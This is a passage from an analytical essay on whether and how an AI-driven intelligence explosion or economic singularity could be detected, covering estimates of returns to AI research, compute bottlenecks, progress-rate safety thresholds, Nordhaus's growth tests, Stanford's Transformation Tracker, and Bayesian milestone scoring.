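| 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 24.6 | never |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.0 | never |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| 1.4 | 1.29 | 0.82 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| 2.0 | 1.50 | 0.71 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

The second column uses p = 2 − 1/r, which follows from the same steps. p and r pass 1 together but otherwise differ. Someone who mistook an r of 1.2 for a p of 1.2 would calculate that each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last and that efficiency becomes infinite after 7.7 months (own calculation).

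In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson show how progress could slow or accelerate, using the example of an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, its efficiency doubles, so the same hardware can run two such researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, efficiency becomes infinite after 8 months. They call this accelerating progress on fixed hardware a software intelligence explosion.

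Progress could be fast even with r below 1. They estimate that efficiency was doubling about every six months in 2025. They guess that the doubling time could fall to a month or two once AI does all the research, because a company could run millions of copies of a model on the chips that trained it. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, efficiency would rise about thirtyfold in just under a year. They think this increase might be similar to the yearly gain in 2025 from better software, more hardware and higher spending combined.

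### Estimates of r from past research

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes a "conventional model" that uses historical growth rates to determine whether the loop would explode. If the efficiency of a class of algorithms doubles every 9 months while the research input doubles every 12, then r, the ratio of the two growth rates, is 12/9, or about 1.3 (own illustration). This calculation works only while both grow at steady rates.

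Eth and Davidson rely most on a study of image recognition by researchers at Epoch, who found that efficiency doubled about every 9 months between 2012 and 2022. They used the number of researchers in the field as the research input. Their median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4, which is consistent with both a fizzle and an explosion. Similar analyses gave central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that check whether a logical formula can be true.

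Eth and Davidson also derive a figure of about 4 for algorithms in general, but they urge particular caution about it. They divide the 28 percent a year by which the median class of algorithms improved by the roughly 7 percent a year at which programming jobs and computer science degrees grew in the United States. Most programmers don't design new algorithms, so the 7 percent is a poor measure of growth in research. The 28 percent depends heavily on which classes were sampled, because close to half of them hardly improved, and a few more like these could have pushed the median close to zero.

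Eth and Davidson adjust these figures upward twice to estimate r for modern AI. The first adjustment reflects how better training combines with later improvements, such as fine-tuning and software that lets a model use tools, and could raise r by up to a factor of two. The second accounts for new abilities, which efficiency data do not fully capture, and could double r again. Their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4. Both adjustments are judgements, and either could move an estimate of 0.8 across the dividing line.

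A single r also combines two kinds of progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines capability as the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency as research output per unit of computing power on the tasks it has taken over. Greater efficiency has an effect like adding automated researchers, while greater capability lets them do tasks that people used to do. Capability defined this way can't exceed 100 percent, so once AI performs every research task, any further acceleration has to come from efficiency.

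### Scarce computing power for experiments

Researchers made past software gains while their supply of chips was growing fast, and they needed those chips to test ideas. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs. By that estimate, the rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If experiments need more chips and the number of chips stays fixed, extra AI researchers will have to wait for them.

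How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Suppose r is 1.4 and researchers and computing power contribute equally, so that doubling both doubles research but doubling only one raises it by 41 percent. On fixed hardware, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.16 times as long as the last, instead of 0.82 times, so progress slows instead of accelerating. But if each doubling of efficiency also halves the computing power an experiment needs, twice as many experiments can be run on the same hardware, and the ratio returns to 0.82 (own calculation).

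Eth and Davidson give several reasons to expect the second case. More efficient training reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and researchers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could also choose experiments better, stop failing ones early, or work on prompting and tool use, which need little computing power.

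They also give a reason to expect the opposite. Each increase in computing scale may have made new discoveries easy, and this would stop if hardware stopped growing. In support of this concern, Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress in pretraining, where language models learn from large amounts of text, was about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. In the most extreme case they consider, capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. With training compute fixed, better algorithms would then raise capability only up to a ceiling.

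Direct evidence has not settled the question. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two models of how easily a company can substitute researchers for computing power, using data they collected on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

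Eth and Davidson lower their best guess for r to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. In the table above, a thousandfold gain takes 85 years at r = 0.5 and just over three months at r = 2. They still consider an explosion "at least decently likely". They expect r to fall eventually, because a fixed number of chips can do only so much, but they see no reason to think that this limit lies just above human level. They think the time needed to train each new model would delay an explosion rather than prevent one, since training runs could keep getting shorter. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, however, Ord doubts that the time for a full round of improvement can approach zero.

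### The strength of the loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback loop in AI research is already strong enough to make acceleration self-sustaining, while people still do much of the work. They count acceleration as self-sustaining if AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or training compute. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because writers use it for anything from slight feedback to full automation. Meeting their threshold today would not establish an "intelligence explosion", a term they reserve for finite-time divergence, because returns could diminish later.

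In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research produces better algorithms. Economists measure each of these links by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 percent change in another. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three factors is above 1:

- the returns to research, r;
- the response of research effort to AI capability;
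- the response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency.

The calculation sets r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark results. Based on past models, the last factor is about 6.5 when capability is defined as the exponential of the index. The product therefore exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than about 15 percent (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

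The actual gain was probably smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, which gives a loop strength of 0.56, where 1 is the threshold (own calculation). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

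The result depends heavily on the inputs. The columns below use the staff estimate and the range of 1.4 to 2 from a survey of technical workers by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The rows use three of the published rates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list. All cells assume research inputs triple each year (own calculation).

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain of 1.4 | Productivity gain of 2 | Productivity gain of 4 |
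|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the most generous combination gives an r above 1, and that value is probably too high. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are now growing faster than threefold a year, the same algorithmic progress implies a lower r.

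Averaging over 16 points could also hide a recent increase. If the first eight points raised productivity by only 20 percent, the last eight must have raised it 3.3-fold for a fourfold total. That is about 15 percent per point, which is at the threshold (own calculation). Cunningham and colleagues think the return has probably been rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration is "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the least certain link.

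Even a loop above the threshold might produce only a short burst of growth. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cut that stage's computing needs to zero, training would still need half as much computing power as before, and progress would stop until someone improved the other stage. AI might also get better mainly at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. Algorithms could then improve faster and faster without the rest of the economy speeding up to match.

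The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and he credits the model of Cunningham and colleagues for his diagram of its strength. Their own generous figure of 0.56 is short by a factor of only 1.8. If their other numbers are kept, a shortfall of 5 to 10 times would mean that AI had raised research productivity by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.6 over the same 16 points, instead of 4 (own calculation). That range overlaps the lower part of the range from METR's survey, so Naam's conclusion is plausible if outside technical workers are a better guide than Anthropic's staff. Naam says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and he calls for better data.

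The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues is also closer to Eth and Davidson's view than it appears. Eth and Davidson assume that AI already does all the research, so doubling efficiency doubles research effort and the last two factors multiply to 1. Under that assumption, the r of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use would put the loop exactly at the threshold (own calculation). Cunningham and colleagues find no self-sustaining acceleration today mainly because AI still does only part of the research.

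### Money and hardware as part of the loop

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy with research in several sectors. With software research fully automated and 5 percent automation in other sectors, the simulation reached a singularity within six years. Davidson also worked on the 2025 estimate of r, and Basil Halperin is one of the nine economists behind the September calibration, so the different results do not come from rival groups of researchers.

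They come from different assumptions. Automation in this simulation goes far beyond today's level, and growth gets further support because progress in one field of research helps others and higher output pays for more research. Cunningham and colleagues show how such effects add up. If the software loop had a strength of 0.6 and the extra computing power and data bought with AI's earnings added 0.5, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate, although neither part could sustain the acceleration alone (own illustration). They left these economic loops out of their calibration partly because they expect them to be slower. Including them would also require estimating five more elasticities.

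Forethought roughly estimates the probability that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself once AI has automated AI research: about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. Acceleration is more likely if all three operate together. But chip production requires factories, so a singularity through that loop could take much longer than one through software.

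The simulation by Davidson and colleagues also depends on how tasks combine. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on the same model, gives 13 percent task automation as the threshold for fully explosive growth, with the caveat that this figure assumes Cobb-Douglas aggregation. Under this formula, total output is the product of all task outputs, each raised to a power equal to the task's share. If AI increased output a millionfold in 13 percent of tasks, total output would rise sixfold even if nothing else improved (own calculation). If the other 87 percent had to keep pace, as when a factory needs every part to finish a car, total output would hardly rise.

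Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks matter but argue that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. An observer should therefore track how fast the share of automated tasks is rising, since growth could trail off if that share is large but stable and keep accelerating if it is smaller but rising quickly.

### Thresholds on the speed of progress

Anyone who distrusts these estimates can monitor the speed of progress directly. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose common thresholds because AI companies describe dangerous capabilities in different terms and often use internal tests, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. They base their thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons on expected harm. Automated AI research could worsen many different risks, so they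 base its threshold on a substantial increase in the rate of AI progress. To detect such an increase, they propose quantifying AI progress, determining the baseline trend, and checking whether a model breaks it.

Each step involves a choice that can change the result. An observer might measure progress by algorithmic efficiency or by scores on a capability index, and one could accelerate without the other. The baseline also depends on which years it covers. If an index used to rise 1 point a month and has recently risen 2, a jump to 4 points a month is a fourfold acceleration over the old trend but only twofold over the recent one (own illustration).

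The last step is to specify how large the acceleration must be and how long it must last. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies could commit not to exceed a set pace without taking specific precautions, for example five times the recent rate of software progress. If efficiency normally doubles every six months, at five times that pace it would double about every 36 days. Over three months, it would rise 5.7-fold instead of 1.4-fold (own calculation).

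A lower threshold would give earlier warning but more false alarms. Suppose a company releases a model every four months on average, each with four months' worth of normal progress. If two releases fall within the same three months, progress over that window looks 2.7 times faster than the trend, which is enough to trigger a twofold threshold but not a fivefold one. However, if the rule required three months at five times the normal speed, it could be confirmed only after fifteen months' worth of normal progress had taken place (own calculation).

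Anterola and colleagues say that their threshold for the rate of progress covers the language on automated research in the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In their comparison of cyber thresholds, OpenAI's describes what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes the harm it could add, so a model could cross one and not the other. For AI research, the equivalent difference is between the share of the work that AI can do and the resulting speed of progress.

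Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, which the company says has not happened yet. A system could meet this definition without progress accelerating. If r were 0.5 after full automation, for example, each doubling of efficiency would take twice as long as the last. Acceleration could also begin while people still did some of the research.

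The share of research work that AI does can be a misleading guide to how much it speeds up research. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1.33 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work to double the speed, and 80 percent to make it five times as fast (own calculation). These speed-ups are upper limits, because AI takes time too and people have to check its results.

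### Attributing a speed-up to AI

A series of scores and dates is enough to measure the speed of AI progress, but showing that AI caused a speed-up requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without it, because other inputs to AI research are also growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, effective compute grows 13.5-fold (4.5 × 3).

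If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the gain from algorithms would rise from threefold to ninefold a year, and effective compute would grow 40.5-fold a year. An investment boom that tripled the yearly growth in training compute, from 4.5-fold to 13.5-fold, would produce the same total without any help from AI. If growth in training compute instead slowed to 1.5-fold a year just as AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, effective compute would still grow 13.5-fold a year, and someone who looked only at the total would see no change (own calculation).

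The companies' internal productivity data could separate these causes, but the available measures disagree. Anthropic reported that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Its staff estimated a fourfold productivity gain, and technical workers in METR's survey reported a 1.4- to 2-fold gain. A 2025 study found that AI reduced engineers' productivity. These studies covered different people and periods. Lines of code also measure quantity rather than value, and people may misjudge how long a task would have taken without AI.

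The effect of better AI is also hard to separate from the effect of more spending on it. If a company increases its use of AI for coding a hundredfold, some of the speed-up comes from the extra chips. Cunningham and colleagues want a randomized trial that measures how much productivity rises with a more capable model. They also suggest giving research teams random amounts of staff and experimental compute to show how far one can replace the other, though they acknowledge this would be expensive. Their cheapest suggestion is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would be opinions, but they would bear directly on how much a company gains from extra AI researchers when its supply of chips stays the same.

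## The singularity as a break in economic statistics

A speed-up inside AI companies changes most people's lives only if it reaches the wider economy. The economist William Nordhaus therefore defined the singularity by economic growth. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2015) describes a boundary that computing and AI might cross, after which growth would keep rising as improvements spread through the economy. Nordhaus dated the singularity by when growth would reach 20 percent a year. Nordhaus (2017) is a revision with the same title and different tests, and Nordhaus (2021) is the published article.

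Fast progress in computing does not guarantee such growth. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014, yet American productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and has been much slower since 1970. Nordhaus explains that production also needs labour, energy and materials, so the effect of cheap computing depends on how easily computing can replace them.

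### Why an elasticity of 1 matters

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms replace one input with another when relative prices change. Suppose the price of information capital, such as computers and software, halves relative to wages. If the elasticity is 1, firms use twice as much of it per worker, so the split of spending between information capital and labor stays the same. At 1.25 they use 2.38 times as much, and spending on it rises by 19 percent relative to spending on labor. At 0.5 they use only 1.41 times as much, and relative spending falls by 29 percent (own calculation).

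The usual formula for output with a constant elasticity of substitution σ is Y = [0.3K^ρ + 0.7L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where K is information capital adjusted for quality, L is labour and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. At σ = 1 it becomes K^0.3 L^0.7. In the table, output starts at 1 and capital's share of income at 30 percent, and information capital then rises a millionfold while labour stays fixed (own calculation).

| Elasticity σ | Output | Capital's share of income |
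|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.43 | almost 0% |
| 1 | 63 | 30% |
| 1.25 | 4,800 | 87% |

If the elasticity is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck, and even infinite information capital could not raise output by more than a fixed amount. If it is above 1, growth accelerates in three steps:

1. As information capital improves, its share of income rises towards 100 percent.
2. Output growth is an average of the growth of capital (including quality improvements) and the growth of labour, weighted by their income shares. A larger share for the fast-growing input therefore raises output growth.
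3. People save part of the extra output and invest it in more information capital, which raises growth again.

In Nordhaus's simulation, labour is constant, capital improves by 10 percent a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages also rise very quickly, although workers' share of income falls towards zero. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes, so the acceleration doesn't require feedback in AI research.

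Nordhaus calls this growth unbounded, but even when capital receives nearly all income, the growth rate rises only exponentially, so output stays finite on every date (own calculation). The model therefore has no date of infinite output that could define the singularity, and the 20 percent threshold is a choice.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus worked out what the model would imply for American statistics and checked each prediction. The table covers both working papers.

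| Measure | Prediction | US data | Result | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | Shifts towards goods whose prices fall fastest | Shifted slightly away from them, 1929–2012 | Negative | 2015 |
| Elasticity between capital and labour | Above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous | 2017 |
| Productivity growth | Accelerates | 1.0% a year in 2000–14, far below its peak | Negative | Both |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive | Both |
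| Capital relative to output | Rises ever faster | Fell 0.2% a year in 2000–12 | Negative | Both |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive | Both |
| Productivity outside the IT industries | Accelerates, if official figures miss gains in IT | No general acceleration, 1987–2014 | Negative | 2017 |
| Price of capital goods relative to wages | Falls ever faster | Fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s and 0.5% in 2000–12 | Negative | 2015 |
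| Real wages | Accelerate | Rose 2.0% a year in the 1990s and 1.1% in 2000–13 | Negative | 2015 |

The 2015 paper has seven tests, one of consumer demand and six of production. Five were negative and two were positive. By 2017, Nordhaus had concluded that consumers' choices could raise growth only to the rate of the information sector, which would not be a singularity, so he stopped counting the demand test. He also replaced the tests of capital-goods prices and wages with tests of the elasticity and of mismeasurement. That left six tests, of which four were negative or ambiguous and two were weakly positive.

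The elasticity determines whether the mechanism can work, and the evidence on it is poor. Using data for 1948 to 2014, Nordhaus estimated it at 1.08, assuming that technology improved labour and capital equally. When he allowed technology to persistently improve one more than the other, the estimate fell to 0.66. For information capital alone, most long-run estimates were above 1, but the estimate for computers after 2000 was 0.60.

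Nordhaus projected the two positive series forward to see how far away the singularity was. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share of income passes 80 percent. Rising 0.47 percentage points a year, the share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would need more than a century to become as dominant. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

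These projections assume steady trends, while the hypothesis predicts acceleration. In a version of his model that starts with a 30 percent capital share, a capital stock worth 2.5 years of output, 20 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation, capital's share rises by 0.6 percentage points a year in the first decade. At that pace it would take another 75 years to reach 80 percent, but in the model it takes about 50 (own calculation).

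The same calculation also supports Nordhaus's verdict because output in it is growing at almost 6 percent a year by the time capital's share reaches 40 percent, and US output did not grow nearly that fast. The rise in capital's share therefore probably had other causes. Nordhaus acknowledges that economists do not understand the rise well, and that some attribute much of it to housing or measurement error.

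His argument about mismeasurement contains an arithmetic error. In both working papers, he estimates that consumers' purchases of information technology make up about 2.5 percent of GDP. If official figures understated productivity growth in those products by 10 percent a year, he writes, they would understate growth in the whole economy by 0.025 percent. The correct figure is 0.25 percent (own calculation), which is a quarter of measured productivity growth in 2000–14. But he considers 10 percent an upper bound, and a constant understatement would make growth look slower without hiding an acceleration.

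A commenter in the forum thread *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* objected that Nordhaus used a fairly small amount of short-term data and a model built on strong assumptions about technological change. His data series cover one country and end by 2015, before today's AI systems existed. Nordhaus called his conclusion tentative and suggested that others repeat the tests as new data came in.

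### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) takes a similar approach. It introduces the Transformation Tracker, a set of twelve indicators for the United States. The lab is looking for an economic transformation at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but much faster.

Nordhaus's 2021 article has the same six tests as the 2017 revision, and the tracker keeps three of them: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of capital. The tracker omits the elasticity because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret. It also omits productivity gains that official accounts miss, because no regular data on them exist, though the lab hopes to add them later.

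The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because nobody can be sure which way it would move. Firms might accumulate capital before it raised output much, but eventually each unit of capital could produce far more. In the version of Nordhaus's model above, the direction depends on how statisticians value capital. Over forty years, the capital stock falls from 2.5 to 1.4 years of output if they value it at what it cost to build, but the ratio rises about thirtyfold if they adjust capital for quality (own calculation).

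The lab added growth in output, labour productivity, energy use and electricity generation, as well as real interest rates. It also measures the share of spending on a product that goes to capital along the whole supply chain. Suppose a manufacturer sells a device for $100 and pays $30 to owners of capital, $40 to workers and $30 for parts, and the parts supplier pays $20 to capital and $10 to workers. Capital's share is then 50 percent (own illustration). A share of 100 percent would mean that machines could make more machines without any human labour.

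The ratings of 1 July 2026 were as follows.

| Evidence for transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy use; capital's supply-chain share in electronics and in the industry where it is highest |
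| Contradictory | None |

The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

### How the tracker defines "no change"

To rate an indicator, the lab needs to know how much it would vary without any transformation. It simulates this in five steps:

1. It converts each share s to ln(s/(1 − s)), because a share cannot go below 0 or above 100 percent and the converted number has no limits.
2. It fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and allows for deviations that persist for a while, as in a recession.
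3. It uses the fitted model to generate many artificial histories and refits the model to each. The spread of results shows how uncertain the trend is.
4. From each refitted model, it simulates values after 2019, centred on the trend's level in 2010.
5. It compares a one-year average of the real data with the same average in the simulations.

A value at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one from the 80th up to the 95th counts as mild evidence. A value at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory, and one between the 20th and 80th counts as neutral. If nothing had changed and the model were correct, an indicator would have a 5 percent chance of a strong rating and a 15 percent chance of a mild one.

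The probability of a transformation can still be well below 95 percent after a strong rating. Suppose an observer initially puts it at 10 percent, and a transformation would produce a strong rating half the time. One strong rating should then raise the probability to 53 percent (own calculation). It would rise less if something other than AI could easily have produced the same rating.

### Twelve chances of a false alarm

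With twelve indicators, a false alarm is quite likely. If the indicators were independent and nothing had changed, there would be a 54 percent chance (0.95^12) that none reached the 95th percentile, and so a 46 percent chance that at least one did. To reduce the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, the lab would have to set the cut-off for each indicator at about the 99.6th percentile (own calculation).

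The July ratings seem harder to attribute to chance than a single false alarm. Under the same assumptions, two or more strong ratings would occur 12 percent of the time, and six or more mild or strong ratings would occur only 2 percent of the time (own calculation).

But the indicators are not independent. Software appears in two of the capital shares, electricity is closely tied to total energy use, and output growth helps determine both measures of productivity growth. Suppose a country has 40 units of software, 60 of R&D and 900 of other business capital. If only software doubles, two indicators rise. Software's share of software and R&D goes from 40 to 57 percent, and the share of the two together in business capital goes from 10 to 13.5 percent (own illustration).

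Such overlap makes it less likely that any indicator gets a positive rating but more likely that several do at once. If the twelve indicators were four groups of three that always moved together, instead of being independent, the chance of at least one strong rating would fall from 46 to 19 percent, and the chance of six or more mild or strong ratings would rise from 2 to 18 percent (own calculation). The true overlap is somewhere between these two cases, so July's six positive ratings are weaker evidence than they first appear.

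Trends that began before 2010 can also produce positive ratings, because the lab holds each trend flat from 2010 in its simulations. Suppose a share has risen by half a point a year since 1997, with typical deviations of 1.5 points. In 2015 it would be 2.5 points above its 2010 level, which is about the 95th percentile. By 2026 it would be 8 points above, and its rating would be strong even though the trend had never changed. This example is the report's own, and it ignores the conversion in step 1 and uncertainty about the trend.

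This seems to have happened with both strong ratings. In its notes, the lab describes each series as continuing its historical upward trend. The lab chose the flat line deliberately, partly because it wants to count the persistence of a trend as evidence. That choice makes sense if the transformation is a gradual build-up that began decades ago. But comparing an indicator with a flat line shows only whether it is higher than in 2010. Finding a break in the series requires comparing the data with the old trend extended forwards.

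### Interest rates as an advance signal

Most indicators describe what has already happened, but interest rates also depend on what people expect. The lab cites a formal argument by Chow and co-authors (2025) that if people expect explosive growth to make them much richer, they have less reason to save now. Borrowers must then offer higher interest to attract savings, so rates could rise before growth does. More productive capital would also raise interest rates directly.

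In a common textbook formula, the real interest rate equals people's impatience plus the consumption growth they expect. If impatience is 1 percent, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 10 percent would raise the rate from 3 to 11 percent (own illustration).

Doubt among investors would make the signal much smaller. Suppose they think there is a 10 percent chance that growth will stay at 2 percent for eight years and then rise to 20 percent for two. That chance raises average expected growth over the decade by only 0.36 percentage points, and the ten-year interest rate by about the same amount (own calculation). Government borrowing or a change in monetary policy could easily have a larger effect. Rates would also not rise in advance of a transformation that investors did not expect.

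The tracker uses the yield on inflation-protected ten-year US government bonds, which the lab describes as elevated but not decisively outside its historical range. Nordhaus, by contrast, wrote that real interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated, but his own equations imply that they would rise. In the version of his model above, the return on capital after depreciation rises from 7 to 37 percent in forty years (own calculation).

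### The delay in economic data

GDP growth is at best a lagging indicator of structural change, according to Gulf Times' *Measuring AI's economic impact*. Firms can take years or decades to learn how to use a new technology, as they did with steam and electricity. Economic statistics could therefore look normal long after AI becomes capable of transforming the economy.

Random variation adds to the delay, especially when the change is small, so the statistics are much better for detecting a full economic singularity than its early stages. If annual productivity growth typically varies by 1.5 points around its average, it would take about 14 years to detect a rise in the average from 1 to 2 percent with 80 percent reliability, while a jump to 10 percent would be obvious after one year (own calculation, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm).

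Defenders of these measures can reply that an economic singularity is a claim about the economy. An AI system that passed every test of ability but left output growth at 2 percent would not meet Nordhaus's definition. He argues that economists should weight progress in any technology by the economic value of what it produces, which counts of computations per second do not measure. The Stanford lab prefers direct measures of economic impact to more speculative leading indicators, because a real transformation should eventually show up in the direct measures.

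The reply explains why economic data should be used to decide whether an economic singularity has happened, but not why they would give good warning of one. Nordhaus expected the signs to appear early enough for people to prepare, as they would in his model, where the acceleration takes decades. But in the most extreme scenarios of AI research accelerating itself, software could become a thousand times more efficient within months, which is too fast for the tracker to give early warning because it compares one-year averages. Measures of AI research itself would give earlier warning, but also more false alarms about the economy.

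### Twelve ratings and no total

The tracker does not combine its ratings into one score, which is useful because different economies could get the same score. Suppose strong evidence earned 2 points, mild evidence 1, neutral 0 and contradictory −1. The United States would have scored 8 out of a possible 24 in July 2026. An economy with strong ratings for output growth, both measures of productivity growth and energy use, and neutral ratings for everything else, would also score 8 (own illustration). In that economy, growth would already have accelerated. In the United States, all three measures of output and productivity growth were neutral, while capital and software were taking larger shares. That pattern could be an early stage of Nordhaus's mechanism, or firms could be investing heavily in technology that never pays off.

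Separate ratings also let readers discount an indicator they distrust. Someone who thinks the strong rating for capital's share only reflects an old trend can set it aside without recalculating anything else. But twelve ratings do not give a yes-or-no answer, and people can emphasize whichever ones suit them. A fixed rule could prevent this without adding the indicators up. For example, it could require output growth and productivity growth to both stay above the 95th percentile for three years, whatever the other ten indicators did. Such a rule would be closer to Nordhaus's definition than any total, because he defines the singularity as a rise in growth.

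## The singularity as a weighted score

The Stanford lab leaves its twelve ratings separate, but other authors combine their measures into a composite index that runs from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 percent. They usually give the components weights that add up to 1, multiply each score by its weight and add the results. Then they set a threshold value.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses such a sum to score how general an AI system is. Half the weight goes to the average of four kinds of reasoning (quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal), and the other half goes to sensorimotor ability (sensing and moving). A system that averaged 0.75 for reasoning and scored 0.1 for sensorimotor ability would get 0.43. If someone set the threshold for human-level generality at 0.6, a system with perfect reasoning and no sensorimotor ability would fail with 0.5, but it would pass with 0.8 if all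 five abilities had equal weight (own illustration).

### An 83 percent probability from seven milestones

Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019), in *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, set out to replace opinions about the singularity with a measurement. They equate the singularity with artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses human intelligence. They also require that the machine can be copied and that its existence becomes known, but they assume both, so their calculation covers only AGI.

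They chose nine classes of ability: holism (combining simpler intelligent parts into a higher intelligence), problem-solving, learning, creativity, the search for purposes, reasoning, proactivity, overcoming apparent contradictions, and resolving ambiguous language. Their evidence consists of seven milestones:

- Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997;
- a DeepMind program that taught itself the video game Breakout;
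- AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol at the board game Go;
- AlphaZero, which learned Go without studying human games;
- Libratus, which beat four poker professionals in 2017;
- EQP's 1996 proof of the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in mathematics;
- Watson's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

Each class starts at a probability of 50 percent, and Lara and colleagues update it after each milestone with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The rule is easiest to follow with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 75 percent, for example, is odds of 3 (0.75/0.25). The new odds are the old odds multiplied by a factor, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

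Lara and colleagues give the probabilities but not the factors, which can be found by dividing each set of odds by the previous one. The factors for the holism column are as follows (own calculation).

| Milestone | Factor | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Breakout | 3 | 3 | 75% |
| AlphaGo | 4 | 12 | 92.3% |
| The other four | 1 | 12 | 92.3% |

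The factor of 3 means that a program as good at Breakout would be three times as likely to appear if AI had this ability as if it did not. Lara and colleagues chose such figures by judgement. They assign 50 percent to an achievement that is merely possible and up to 75 percent to one that a system has carried out. A further level covers systems that solve a problem completely, as when researchers proved that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw. A factor of 3 corresponds to 75 percent (75/25), but AlphaGo's factor of 4 corresponds to 80 percent (80/20), which seems to exceed the stated maximum for a system that wins at a game without solving it.

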